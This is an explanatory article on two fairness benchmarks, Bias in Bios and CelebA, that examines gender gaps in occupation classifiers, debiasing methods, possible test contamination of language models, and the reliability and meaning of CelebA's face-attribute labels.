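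Removing more words would not easily solve the problem, because so many are correlated with gender that the researchers consider it unfeasible to delete them all. Men and women in the same occupation can write about themselves differently, but they can also have different specialisms, so some of these words may describe the work itself. For example, a doctor who specialises in women's health has a professional reason to mention women.

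Training on scrubbed text can make a classifier rely more on gendered words if it is later used on ordinary text. When De-Arteaga and colleagues gave the scrubbed-text network biographies that still contained "she", it placed much more attention on that word than the network trained on the original text did. The scrubbed training data did not contain "she", but the pretrained embeddings place the word close to others that the network had learned to use.

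*Null It Out* removes the patterns in the embeddings from which a simple classifier can predict gender, but leaves the words in place. With fastText embeddings, this cut the correlation between the gaps and the share of women from 0.896 to 0.425, well below the 0.71 that De-Arteaga and colleagues found after scrubbing. It also lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 73.0%, a much larger drop than scrubbing caused.

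## What can Bias in Bios not show about fair hiring?

De-Arteaga and colleagues built Bias in Bios with recruitment in mind, but the dataset has no job applicants, vacancies, assessments of how well people do their work, or decisions by employers. A classifier succeeds if it recovers the occupation that a biography originally stated. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe identifying someone's current occupation as the simplest task for recruiting software, which may also have to judge skills, interests and potential.

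Hiring often means choosing among people who share an occupation. A hospital that advertises for a surgeon mostly hears from surgeons and needs to know which is best. A classifier could recognise every male and female surgeon in Bias in Bios, and a hiring tool built on the same model could still rank the women lower.

An advantage of the narrow task is that its labels are fairly trustworthy. They come from what people, or someone who knew them, wrote about their work, not from an employer's opinion. In hiring records, a rejection may reflect a manager's prejudice, and a classifier that predicts that rejection is counted as accurate.

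### Who is missing

People with online biographies differ from the wider workforce. About 30% of those in the dataset are professors, and the 28 occupations include poets, DJs and comedians but no drivers, cleaners or shop assistants. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge this difference but think it is unlikely to undermine their findings. That is reasonable for their main claim, because one large set of biographies is enough to show that a gender gap can survive the removal of names and pronouns. But the dataset doesn't show how large the gap would be among applicants for ordinary jobs.

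The dataset also doesn't record race, so Romanov and colleagues inferred it from names. For each person, they averaged the probability of being white based on first name and the probability based on surname, then randomly assigned the person to a group using that average. Mistakes in this process mix the two groups and make them look more alike. If a fifth of each inferred group belonged in the other, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6. The true racial gaps may therefore be larger than the small ones they found.

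### Does a gap mean that the classifier is biased?

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the gap remaining after scrubbing could arise because men and women describe themselves differently or because they have different specialisms. They don't choose between these explanations, and the dataset can't show which is right because it doesn't record specialisms. They cite a study of LinkedIn that found women more modest about their accomplishments, which lends some support to the idea that men and women describe themselves differently.

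Bias in Bios gives professors of nursing and professors of engineering the same label, though their biographies have little in common. If most nursing professors are women, and a classifier mistakes some of them for nurses, the true positive rate for female professors will fall even if the classifier ignores every gendered word. By contrast, in an example from Romanov and colleagues, the classifier is plainly at fault if a mention of softball makes it less likely to recognise a software engineer.

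A woman whom the classifier misses doesn't appear in the recruiter's search, whatever caused the error, but the remedy depends on the cause. If pronouns cause the error, a developer can remove them or train the model to ignore them. If specialisms cause it, the model needs to get better at telling nursing professors from nurses, and forcing the rates to match could make it ignore words that describe people's work.

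The clearest evidence of bias from this dataset therefore comes from experiments that change only a name or pronoun, because differences in specialism can't explain the result. A TPR gap alone still shows that a model correctly identifies men's and women's occupations at different rates in this kind of text, which is a good reason to examine any recruiting tool that uses the model. A small gap is much weaker evidence that the tool is fair, since the tool may treat people unfairly at a step the dataset doesn't test.

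### Attempts to shrink the gap

Romanov and colleagues tried to reduce the gap without using anyone's recorded gender or race. They represented each name as a list of numbers, $n$, taken from word embeddings, in which names with similar social associations tend to be close together. During training, they penalised the classifier if its confidence in a person's true occupation, $p$, varied with the name:

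$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{28}\sum_{y} \lVert \text{Cov}(p, n \mid Y=y) \rVert$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary prediction error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A second version sorted the names into clusters and penalised differences in average confidence between clusters. Both versions need names only during training.

Neither version reduced the gender gap much on the biographies. The best result lowered the RMS gap from 17.3 points to 16.5, while scrubbing alone lowered it to 11.1. On Adult, the first version cut the gap from 29.9 points to 16.3. The researchers suggest that Adult was easier because it has fewer features and records sex and race explicitly. The classifier also overfitted on the biographies. With the stronger penalty, the gap was only 5 points on the training data. Another likely reason for the difference is that Adult contains no names,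 so the researchers invented them from each person's recorded sex and race. Those names revealed both attributes more clearly than real names do.

*Null It Out* had more success by changing the classifier's input. The method first trains a simple linear classifier to predict gender from the numbers that represent a biography. This gives a direction $w$ along which men's and women's biographies differ, and the method removes that part of every biography's representation $x$:

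$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

It then trains a new gender classifier on what is left and repeats the process. The experiment used 100 rounds for the bag of words, 150 for fastText and 300 for BERT. Each round used people from one randomly chosen occupation.

| Representation | RMS gap before | RMS gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 20.3 points | 12.4 points | 78.2% | 80.1% |
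| fastText | 18.4 points | 8.9 points | 78.1% | 73.0% |
| BERT | 18.4 points | 9.5 points | 80.9% | 75.2% |

The method hides gender only from linear classifiers. In a separate test on single-word embeddings, it cut a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender associations from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) later found, also in a test on single words, that one well-chosen projection hid gender about as well as 35 successive ones and distorted the embeddings less.

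A gap can also shrink without the model losing its bias. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on four versions of the biographies: the original, a scrubbed version, and two with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, one made by discarding biographies (subsampling) and the other by repeating some (oversampling). They then froze the language model and retrained only the last layer, which makes the prediction, on the original data. The table shows the correlation between the TPR gap and the share of women in each occupation, averaged over repeated runs.

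| Training data | Correlation at first | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling looked like by far the best method, but most of its benefit disappeared. The model still contained the information about gender, and the last layer had merely learned not to use it. This is a serious problem for a developer who adapts the supposedly debiased model to another task, though not for one who keeps the whole classifier unchanged.

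How much scrubbing helped depended on the metric. Scrubbing hardly changed the correlation, but it nearly halved violations of sufficiency, from 9.45 to 4.93. Sufficiency requires that men and women who receive the same prediction have the same mix of true occupations.

### One model, three test sets

Changing the make-up of the test data can reverse a conclusion about the same model. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, trained RoBERTa on the original biographies and tested it on the original test set and on two versions with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The first two rows below give correlations with the share of women in each occupation. The last two rows measure violations, so zero is best. Independence requires men and women to receive the same mix of predictions.

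| Metric | Original test set | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision gap (correlation) | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

On the original test set, predictions of "nurse" and other mostly female occupations were more often correct for women than for men. On the balanced sets, they were more often correct for men.

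For example, suppose a classifier has to tell nurses from physicians, and the test set has 100 female and 100 male physicians.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses recognised as nurses | 90% | 80% |
| Physicians mistaken for nurses | 20% | 5% |
| Precision with 180 female and 20 male nurses | 162/182 = 89% | 16/21 = 76% |
| Precision with 20 female and 20 male nurses | 18/38 = 47% | 16/21 = 76% |

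The classifier predicts "nurse" too often for women. When most nurses are women, these predictions are usually right, so the error lowers precision only slightly. Once the researcher discards most of the female nurses, misclassified female physicians make up more than half of the women it classifies as nurses. The TPR gap stays at 10 points because it doesn't depend on the number of nurses.

Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets, arguing that data for measuring bias should be as unbiased as possible. This makes sense for comparing models. But a recruiter searching the web for nurses will find mostly women, so a test set with the original gender mix is a better guide to how many of the search results will be wrong.

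The result also depends on how the dataset is balanced, since the sufficiency figure is 12 times as high on the subsampled set as on the oversampled one. This may be partly because subsampling leaves very few people in some occupations, which makes differences between distributions look larger. Researchers rarely report enough metrics to notice such conflicts. Orgad and Belinkov examined 36 papers on reducing gender bias in language technology and found that nearly all used three or fewer metrics of performance on an actual task, and about a third used none.

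### Small groups and different copies

A single occupation can account for much of the RMS gap. In Romanov and colleagues' original classifier, the occupation with the largest gap, one of 28, contributes $51.1^2/28 \approx 93$ to a mean square of $17.3^2 \approx 299$, or about 31%. Leaving it out would lower the RMS gap to about 14.6 points, a larger reduction than the team's penalties achieved. After scrubbing, the largest gap accounts for about 43% of the mean square.

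Some of these gaps are partly noise because some groups, such as female rappers, are small. If a classifier correctly identifies the occupation of 80% of both men and women, the standard error of the measured gap is about 7 points for rappers and half a point for professors. The RMS gap still weights the two occupations equally.

The near-complete copies of the dataset differ in size by only about 1%, which is unlikely to change an overall result much. Smaller samples under the same name are a bigger concern. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* uses 30,000 biographies drawn at random from the test data. A sample of that size would include about 10 female rappers. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* describes the full dataset as having around 300,000 biographies and uses 27,752 of them, spread evenly over the occupations. Professors make up about 4% of this version instead of 30%,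 so accuracy on it isn't comparable with accuracy on the original.

### Results with current language models

*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (October 2026) compares 16 open language models with between 0.36 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each model had to choose one of the 28 occupations without any training on the task. Accuracy ranged from 13.9% to 74.6%. Even the best model did worse than the much simpler bag-of-words classifier in *Null It Out*, which had 255,710 training examples. The leading commercial models are far larger than any of these 16.

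The gap in this comparison is the total variation distance between the occupations predicted for women and for men:

$$\text{Gap} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \left| P(\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{female}) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{male}) \right|$$

| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28.7% | 13.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% | 20.7 points |
| Gemma2-9B | 74.6% | 23.5 points |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8% | 28.7 points |

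SmolLM2-1.7B had the smallest gap but was wrong about 71% of the time. The gap is calculated without the true labels, so even a perfect classifier would have a gap of at least 16 points, because nurses, psychologists, models and dietitians make up about 21% of the women in the dataset but only 5% of the men. SmolLM2-1.7B's gap is smaller than that only because it makes so many mistakes.

A model's accuracy also depends on the form of the question. In that comparison, a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was right 47.1% of the time, while guessing would be right about 4% of the time. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, from August 2026, a version of the same model was right 83.4% of the time, but it only had to choose between the true occupation and one related alternative, such as nurse or physician, so guessing would be right half the time.

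### Might the models have read the answers?

Developers commonly train language models on Common Crawl, the web archive from which the biographies came. On the original pages, the sentence stating the person's occupation comes just before the text given to the classifier. A language model's training data therefore contains both the input and the correct label if it includes such a page.

The size of this effect on the scores is unknown. The modest accuracy of the 16 open models suggests that they had not memorised most of the biographies, but larger models tend to memorise more. The effect on the gender gap is even harder to predict, because it depends on which biographies a model has memorised. If it had memorised more biographies of male surgeons than of female surgeons, the gap would widen for reasons unrelated to how it classifies unfamiliar biographies.

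*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* reports that further training on real biographies raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's summary gap from 10.3 to 13.2 and lowered its accuracy from 83.4% to 80.1%. The researchers then trained the model repeatedly on biographies it had written. When each of these began with the opening words of a real one, the gap reached 19.4 after five rounds. When the model worked from three complete examples instead, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth, while accuracy dropped to 71.7%. So training on more biographies of this kind doesn't necessarily make a model look fairer or more accurate. But the test biographies were kept out of this training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model has already seen them.

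Researchers could check this more directly by collecting biographies written after a model's training data ends. They could then compare the model's accuracy and gender gap on the new and old biographies, using the same mix of occupations. They could also replace the full names in the old biographies with others that suggest the same gender. If accuracy fell sharply, the model had probably been recognising particular people.

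## How reliable are CelebA's labels?

CelebA's labels, unlike the occupations in Bias in Bios, come from paid annotators who looked at photographs of celebrities and decided whether each of 40 attributes applied. Some attributes, such as eyeglasses or a hat, are easy to see, but others, such as "attractive" or "big nose", are matters of opinion.

Liu and colleagues took the photographs from CelebFaces, an existing face recognition collection. CelebA has about 20 images of each person and just over eight million labels. Liu and colleagues divided the celebrities between training, validation and test sets so that nobody appears in more than one. The test set has about 20,000 images but only about 1,000 people. A margin of error calculated as if every image were independent will be too small, because photographs of the same person tend to resemble one another.

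### Who assigned the labels?

Liu and colleagues write only that "a professional labeling company" annotated the images. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017), a study of automated beauty contests, reports that 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China, did the work over three months. The study's researchers exchanged about a dozen emails with Ziwei Liu, the CelebA paper's lead author.

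The same study estimates that each worker labelled about 70 images an hour, making about 50 decisions a minute. That estimate seems far too high. If only one worker labelled each image, each worker had about 4,050 images and would have finished in just over a week at that speed. Spread over three months of five-day weeks, the work comes to about 62 images a day, or five decisions a minute, so 70 may be the daily figure. The actual pace depends on how many people labelled each image, which Liu and colleagues don't report.

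CelebA's documentation doesn't define the attributes. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) add that it gives little information about how the annotators resolved ambiguous cases or how consistently they applied the categories.

### Gender, age and race

Fairness researchers usually use "Male" as the sensitive attribute, and sometimes "Young". According to Dataset Ninja, a website that catalogues image datasets, 84,434 images (42%) are marked male and 156,734 (77%) young. Both labels record how a person looked to an annotator. The celebrities did not report their own gender, and CelebA does not give their ages.

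Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, point out that the "Male" label could refer to sex assigned at birth, gender identity or outward appearance. They assume it refers to appearance, because the annotators saw only photographs. The label has only two values, like the gender recorded in Bias in Bios.

The annotators also seem to have judged men and women by different standards when labeling them "young". Ramaswamy and colleagues show three men marked young who look older than three women marked not young. If this is common, a researcher who compares "young" men with "young" women is comparing people of different ages.

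The labels can also differ between photographs of the same person. Liu and Guo (2018), in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, found such contradictions even for gender. Some may arise because CelebA assigns photographs to the wrong person. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, cite an earlier correction of the identities that kept 197,477 of the images and 9,996 of the people.

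Race is not among the 40 attributes. The closest is "Pale Skin", which Park and He caution is not a validated measure of skin tone or race. To study skin tone, *Fairness GAN* (2018) labelled one photograph of each of the 10,177 celebrities and copied the result to that person's other photographs. Models can still learn to detect race without a label for it. When Liu and colleagues trained a network only to tell people apart, some of its units came to respond to race. A researcher who has only the original labels cannot check whether a classifier uses race.

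### What the "attractive" label records

About half of the images are marked attractive, but in the training set the share is 67.9% for images not marked male and 27.9% for those marked male, according to *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022). *Fairness GAN* treats being marked attractive as a favourable outcome, like being hired or admitted, and on that reading CelebA discriminates against men.

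Park and He found a more complicated pattern. They sorted the other 39 attributes into seven clusters of traits that tend to occur together, then assigned each image to the cluster for which it had the largest share of the traits. One cluster combines youth, makeup, jewellery and smiling. Another combines "Male" with facial hair, baldness, grey hair, a double chin and neckties.

| Cluster | Women marked attractive | Men marked attractive |
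|---|---|---|
| Youth, makeup, smiling | 74.7% | 28.4% |
| Facial hair, ageing, neckties | 5.9% | 9.9% |

From the first cluster to the second, the share of images marked attractive falls much more for women than for men. Park and He see this as consistent with a double standard in which women's attractiveness depends more on looking young and feminine. But the figure for women in the second cluster is uncertain, because its standard error implies that the cluster contains only about 120 images of women, of which about seven are marked attractive. These women are also an unusual comparison group, since they share most of their attributes with bearded or balding men.

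A classifier that predicts "attractive" well has learned the taste of 50 young adults in China, who, according to the 2017 study, were mostly judging Western celebrities. That study also reported no clear association between "attractive" and the other labels. Park and He's results contradict this, since their model predicted "attractive" correctly for 79% of test images using only the other 39 attributes.

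### Consent and the choice of celebrities

The website of the Multimedia Laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, distributes the data for non-commercial research only and states that all the images came from the internet and do not belong to the laboratory. Liu and colleagues describe how they collected the data but don't mention asking the people in the photographs. Celebrities who expect to be photographed haven't thereby agreed to have strangers record whether they are attractive or chubby. Fabris and colleagues call some of the attributes, such as "double chin", potentially offensive. Other researchers have since collected face images with people's consent.

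Celebrities also poorly represent the people a face-analysis system would be used on. Most of them look young, and Liu and colleagues note that professional photographers took the pictures. Makeup, lighting and the choice of photographs to publish affect what a model learns. A gender gap measured on CelebA may therefore be larger or smaller than the gap on ordinary snapshots.

### How often do people agree on the labels?

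Wu and colleagues carried out the most detailed audit of CelebA's labels. They first tested whether people agree on the attributes by having two annotators independently label 1,000 random images for all 40. The annotators agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 attributes, and on high cheekbones, pointy nose and oval face they agreed about as often as if they had tossed coins.

Even the easier attributes had unclear cases. The annotators disagreed about eyeglasses in only three images, all of people with glasses pushed up on their heads. Most of their 14 disagreements about hats involved items such as scarves and visors.

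Agreement of 95% is weaker evidence of reliability for rare attributes. If two annotators each marked a random 3% of people as bald, they would agree on about 94% of the images. Wu and colleagues did not correct for chance agreement in their first test, but they did in their second, which compared CelebA's own labels for duplicate photographs.

To find duplicates, they used face-recognition software to select very similar images of the same person, then checked them by eye. This gave 5,068 pairs that showed the same face in the same pose, often with different brightness or editing. Both images in a pair should have the same labels. For each attribute, the researchers divided the number of contradictory pairs by the number they would expect if the labels were random. If $p$ is the share of these images marked true, the formula is

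$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{contradictory pairs}}{2p(1-p) \times 5068}$$

A score of 0 means perfect consistency, and 1 means that the labels are no better than random.

| Attribute | Images on which the two annotators disagreed (of 1,000) | Contradictory duplicates (of 5,068) | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.005 |
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 0.022 |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 178 | 0.070 |
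| Smiling | 141 | 196 | 0.077 |
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 | 0.083 |
| Young | 169 | 190 | 0.097 |
| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 | 0.136 |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 0.193 |
| Oval face | 466 | 535 | 0.290 |
| Pointy nose | 490 | 860 | 0.425 |

"Male" is among the most consistent attributes. This is reassuring for fairness research, but it shows only that annotators agree on who looks male. The labels that researchers often train classifiers to predict are less reliable. Blond hair, smiling and attractive each had less than 95% agreement.

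Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about high cheekbones on about half of the images, yet CelebA's labels for this attribute contradict each other in only 7% of the duplicate pairs, and Liu and colleagues' network predicted the label correctly 87% of the time. CelebA's annotators may have followed a rule that Wu's didn't. Park and He found a strong correlation (0.68) between this label and smiling, so "high cheekbones" may partly record whether a smile had lifted the person's cheeks. High accuracy on a CelebA attribute therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to recognize the feature the attribute is named after.

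### How often are the labels wrong?

Wu and colleagues then checked the labels for the 12 attributes that people can mostly agree on. For each attribute, two people examined at least 500 images marked true and at least 500 marked false, and settled disagreements by discussing the image again.

| Attribute | Wrong among images marked true | Wrong among images marked false |
|---|---|---|
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% |
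| Wearing necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Wearing necktie | 30.0% | 1.0% |
| Gray hair | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Wearing earrings | 17.0% | 8.1% |
| Mustache | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| Wearing hat | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| Male | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| No beard | 1.2% | 39.2% |

The last row means that 39% of the people marked as having a beard did not have one. The error rates for goatees, necklaces and baldness are higher, although the paper's abstract gives the beard rate, at about 40%, as the highest. The abstract also swaps the two rates for "mouth slightly open".

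Some of these errors depend on whether a researcher uses CelebA's original photographs or the versions cropped to the face. Wu and colleagues judged the cropped versions, so they counted a necklace label as an error if the necklace was visible only in the original. Ramaswamy and colleagues left out the necklace attribute because their cropped images didn't show the neck. Errors in the beard and goatee labels are harder to explain by cropping. Wu and colleagues suggest that short facial hair left room for interpretation.

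A high error rate for a rare attribute may affect few images overall. About 3% of the images in the duplicate pairs are marked bald, so if 43% of those labels are wrong, the errors affect about 1% of all images. But the true positive rate for baldness is calculated only from images marked bald, so nearly half of the labels used to calculate it would be wrong.

Other researchers have estimated how many images have at least one wrong label. In *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues (2022) estimated over 30,000. They trained a classifier and flagged labels that conflicted with its confident predictions. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of all images, more than 67,000, have an error. It concludes that CelebA may not be suitable as a general benchmark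 for classification when one answer is much rarer than the other.

The higher estimate fits Wu and colleagues' audit better, since their error rates imply about 23,000 wrong labels for "mouth slightly open" alone. An automated method can miss mistakes that follow a pattern, because the classifier learns the pattern.

### Correcting one attribute

To see how much the errors matter, Wu and colleagues corrected the "mouth slightly open" label for the whole dataset. They first relabelled the test set by hand, then trained several classifiers on parts of the corrected data and applied them to the remaining images. They accepted the labels for a group of images if the classifiers agreed and a manual check found errors in fewer than 5% of the group. They relabelled small groups of disputed images by hand and sent larger ones through another round. In total, they labelled 60,858 images by hand, or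 30% of the dataset.

They also removed 166 unusable images and marked another 797 as not showing the mouth, for example because the person was holding a microphone in front of it. The table shows how accurate four neural networks were with each combination of labels.

| Training labels | Test labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 94.0–94.2% |
| Original | Cleaned | 85.2–86.0% |
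| Cleaned | Original | 85.3–86.1% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 95.2–95.5% |

Networks that were 94% accurate on the original labels were only about 85% accurate on the cleaned labels. A researcher with only the original data would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The first row also shows that the errors weren't random. According to the audit, about 12% of the original labels were wrong. If those errors had been random, even a perfect detector of open mouths would have matched only about 88% of the original labels. The networks matched 94%, so they must have learned to reproduce some of the annotators' mistakes. Heat maps of one network support this. It focused on the mouth when trained on the cleaned labels, but had no clear focus there when trained on the original ones.

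The cleaned labels are also open to doubt. They mark 63% of the images as showing an open mouth, up from 48%, while the error rates in the audit imply only about 58%. The new definition may explain part of the difference, because it counts a mouth as open if a straw or cigarette is between the lips.

### How label errors can create or hide a gender gap

*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) warns that errors in the test labels make a fairness audit unreliable. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that a share $s$ of the images marked positive in one group don't really have the attribute. Let $t$ be the model's real true positive rate and $f$ its real false positive rate. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', the rate that a researcher measures is

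$$\text{measured TPR} = (1-s)\,t + s f$$

Now suppose that 10% of women's positive labels and 20% of men's are wrong, and that the model never predicts the attribute for someone who lacks it, so $f = 0$.

| | Women | Men | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1: real rate | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Example 1: measured rate | 0.9 × 90% = 81% | 0.8 × 90% = 72% | 9 points |
| Example 2: real rate | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
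| Example 2: measured rate | 0.9 × 80% = 72% | 0.8 × 90% = 72% | 0 points |

In the first example, the model works equally well for men and women but seems worse at recognising men, because the test counts a miss each time the model correctly rejects a wrongly marked image. In the second, the same label errors hide a real gap of 10 points.

Errors in the other direction mainly affect the false positive rate. About 21% of the images marked as not showing an open mouth do show one. A model that detected 90% of open mouths and made no false detections would still have a measured false positive rate of about 19%. If the annotators overlooked open mouths more often in one gender, that gender would have a higher measured rate, and the equalized odds difference would grow.

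The labels are most misleading when a model has learned the annotators' mistakes. For example, annotators might overlook 30% of men's open mouths and 10% of women's. A model that copies their labels exactly will have a measured true positive rate of 100% for both groups, although it misses open mouths three times as often in men as in women. A fairness method that corrected this would score worse on the test.

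Errors in the "Male" label matter much less. They shrink the measured gap, as mistakes in inferring race from names do in Bias in Bios, but at the error rates found in the audit, a true gap of 10 points would still be measured as about 9.6.

### Has anyone measured this in CelebA?

None of these audits reports how often the labels are wrong for men and women separately, so we don't know how much of any gender gap measured on CelebA comes from the annotators. The closest evidence is from Ramaswamy and colleagues, who looked through examples of each attribute but gave no error rates. They judged that the labels for six attributes depended on the person's perceived gender: young, attractive, arched eyebrows, bushy eyebrows, pointy nose and receding hairline. They judged that 14 others, including blond hair, smiling and mouth slightly open, did not have this problem.

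Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, used Wu and colleagues' corrections to study which images had wrong labels for "mouth slightly open". The errors correlated with smiling, blurriness and high cheekbones. Their model did better on the cleaned labels when trained with all three relationships than with only one. They didn't report results by gender, but the link with smiling gives some reason to expect a difference. Park and He found that smiling clusters with makeup and lipstick, so women in CelebA may smile more often.

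For this one attribute, researchers could settle the question by comparing the original labels for the roughly 20,000 test images with Wu and colleagues' corrected labels and counting the errors for men and women. The corrected labels are public, and Wu and colleagues checked the test set by hand.

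## What do fairness tests built on CelebA measure?

To build a fairness test from CelebA, a researcher picks a label that correlates with the sensitive attribute, usually "Male", in the training images. A network trained on those images can then use gender as a shortcut to predict the label. This correlation is called spurious because gender isn't part of the task. The researcher then checks how well the network does on people who don't fit the correlation.

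Some CelebA attributes are so strongly correlated with gender that there are too few positive examples to measure a true positive rate for women. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for techniques that steer image models, reports how much the attributes overlap with "Male" in the 162,770 training images. Men account for 99.96% of the images labelled as having a moustache, which leaves about three images of women, and for 99.63% of those labelled bald, which leaves about 14. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept 26 attributes for their tests, each of which applies to between 1% and 99% of the images of each gender.

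### The blond-hair test

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced the best-known CelebA test in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They trained networks to tell blond hair from darker hair, with gender as the sensitive attribute. *ExMap* (2024) uses the same test and gives the size of each group.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond, training set | 22,880 | 1,387 |
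| Not blond, training set | 71,629 | 66,874 |
| Share blond, training set | 24.2% | 2.0% |
| Blond, test set | 2,480 | 180 |
| Not blond, test set | 9,767 | 7,535 |

Gender alone predicts hair colour poorly in CelebA. Labelling every woman blond and every man not blond would be right for only 55% of the training images, because most of the women aren't blond either. Gender is more useful when the hair colour in a photograph is unclear. The training set has about 3 non-blond women for every blond one, but 48 non-blond men for every blond man, so to maximise accuracy, a classifier should require about 15 times stronger evidence to predict "blond" for a man than for a woman. Classifiers miss female surgeons in Bias in Bios for the same reason.

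With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues' network was 94.8% accurate on the whole test set but only 41.1% accurate on blond men (74 of 180). Such mistakes barely affect overall accuracy, since getting all 180 wrong instead of right would lower it by only 0.9 points.

Their remedy was group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images, while group DRO minimises the average error of whichever group currently has the highest. With $\theta$ for the network's parameters, $\ell$ for its error on one image and $n_g$ for the number of images in group $g$, the goal is

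$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The algorithm gives each of the four groups a weight. After each small batch of images, it raises the weights of groups with large errors, so the network's next adjustments depend more on those groups. It requires each person's gender during training but not afterwards.

At first, group DRO made no difference. A large network can memorise its training images, and these networks were at least 99.9% accurate on every group in training, so no group had low accuracy for the method to give more weight to. The method worked only once the researchers prevented memorisation, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping after one pass through the data. The last row of the table shows the best settings from a wider search.

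| Training | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| One pass | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Best settings | 94.9% | 47.8% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

With the best settings, group DRO classified 74 more of the 180 blond men in the test set correctly than ordinary training did, an improvement far too large to be chance. But it made about 400 more mistakes overall, so it must have made over 470 more on the other three groups.

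Small differences between methods mean much less, because the test set has only 180 photographs of blond men and each one changes the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the network on equal numbers of images from each group, worst-group accuracy reached 83.3%, with the same average accuracy as group DRO. The two methods' worst-group results differ by ten photographs, which could be chance, and a few wrong labels among the 180 would make the comparison even less reliable.

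The researchers also tried group DRO without the "Male" label. They used "wearing lipstick" instead and added four attributes unrelated to the shortcut, which gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, so a rough substitute for gender achieved most of the improvement.

Researchers still use the test, but not always with the same data. *HSFM* (2026) trains on a version with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people. It also includes a harder version with 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men, and 100 each of blond men and non-blond women. Gender predicts hair colour in 98% of those training images, compared with 55% in the original. The harder version's test set has 100 images per group, so each image in the worst group accounts for one percentage point of worst-group accuracy.

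### How the target changes the test

Other papers predict "attractive", "smiling" or "wavy hair". The table compares the base rates of these labels by gender. The rates for "attractive" come from *Through a fair looking-glass*, and those for "smiling" and "wavy hair" are calculated from totals in Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper.

| Target | Women | Men | Demographic parity difference of a perfect classifier |
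|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 67.9% | 27.9% | 40 points |
| Wavy hair | about 45% | about 14% | about 30 points |
| Blond hair | 24.2% | 2.0% | 22 points |
| Smiling | about 54% | about 40% | about 14 points |

Fairness measurements are much steadier when the model predicts smiling instead of blond hair, because the test set has about 3,000 images of smiling men. Smiling is also less correlated with gender, so a model is less likely to use gender as a shortcut.

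To isolate the effect of the correlation, Ramaswamy and colleagues kept high cheekbones as the target and built three training sets of equal size, in which one gender supplied 50%, 70% or 90% of the positive images. With ordinary training, the gap in true positive rate between men and women rose from 7.0 points at 50% to 19.6 at 70% and 31.3 at 90%. Average precision, which summarises how well the network ranks images, fell only from 95.1% to 94.1%.

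The results of fairness tests on CelebA also depend on what its labels mean. Ramaswamy and colleagues sorted CelebA attributes into three categories. Six were "gender-dependent", such as "attractive", and 14 were "gender-independent", such as smiling and blond hair. The third category, "inconsistently labeled", contains wavy hair, straight hair, big lips, big nose, oval face and pale skin. For these, they often disagreed with the labels and couldn't tell positive from negative examples.

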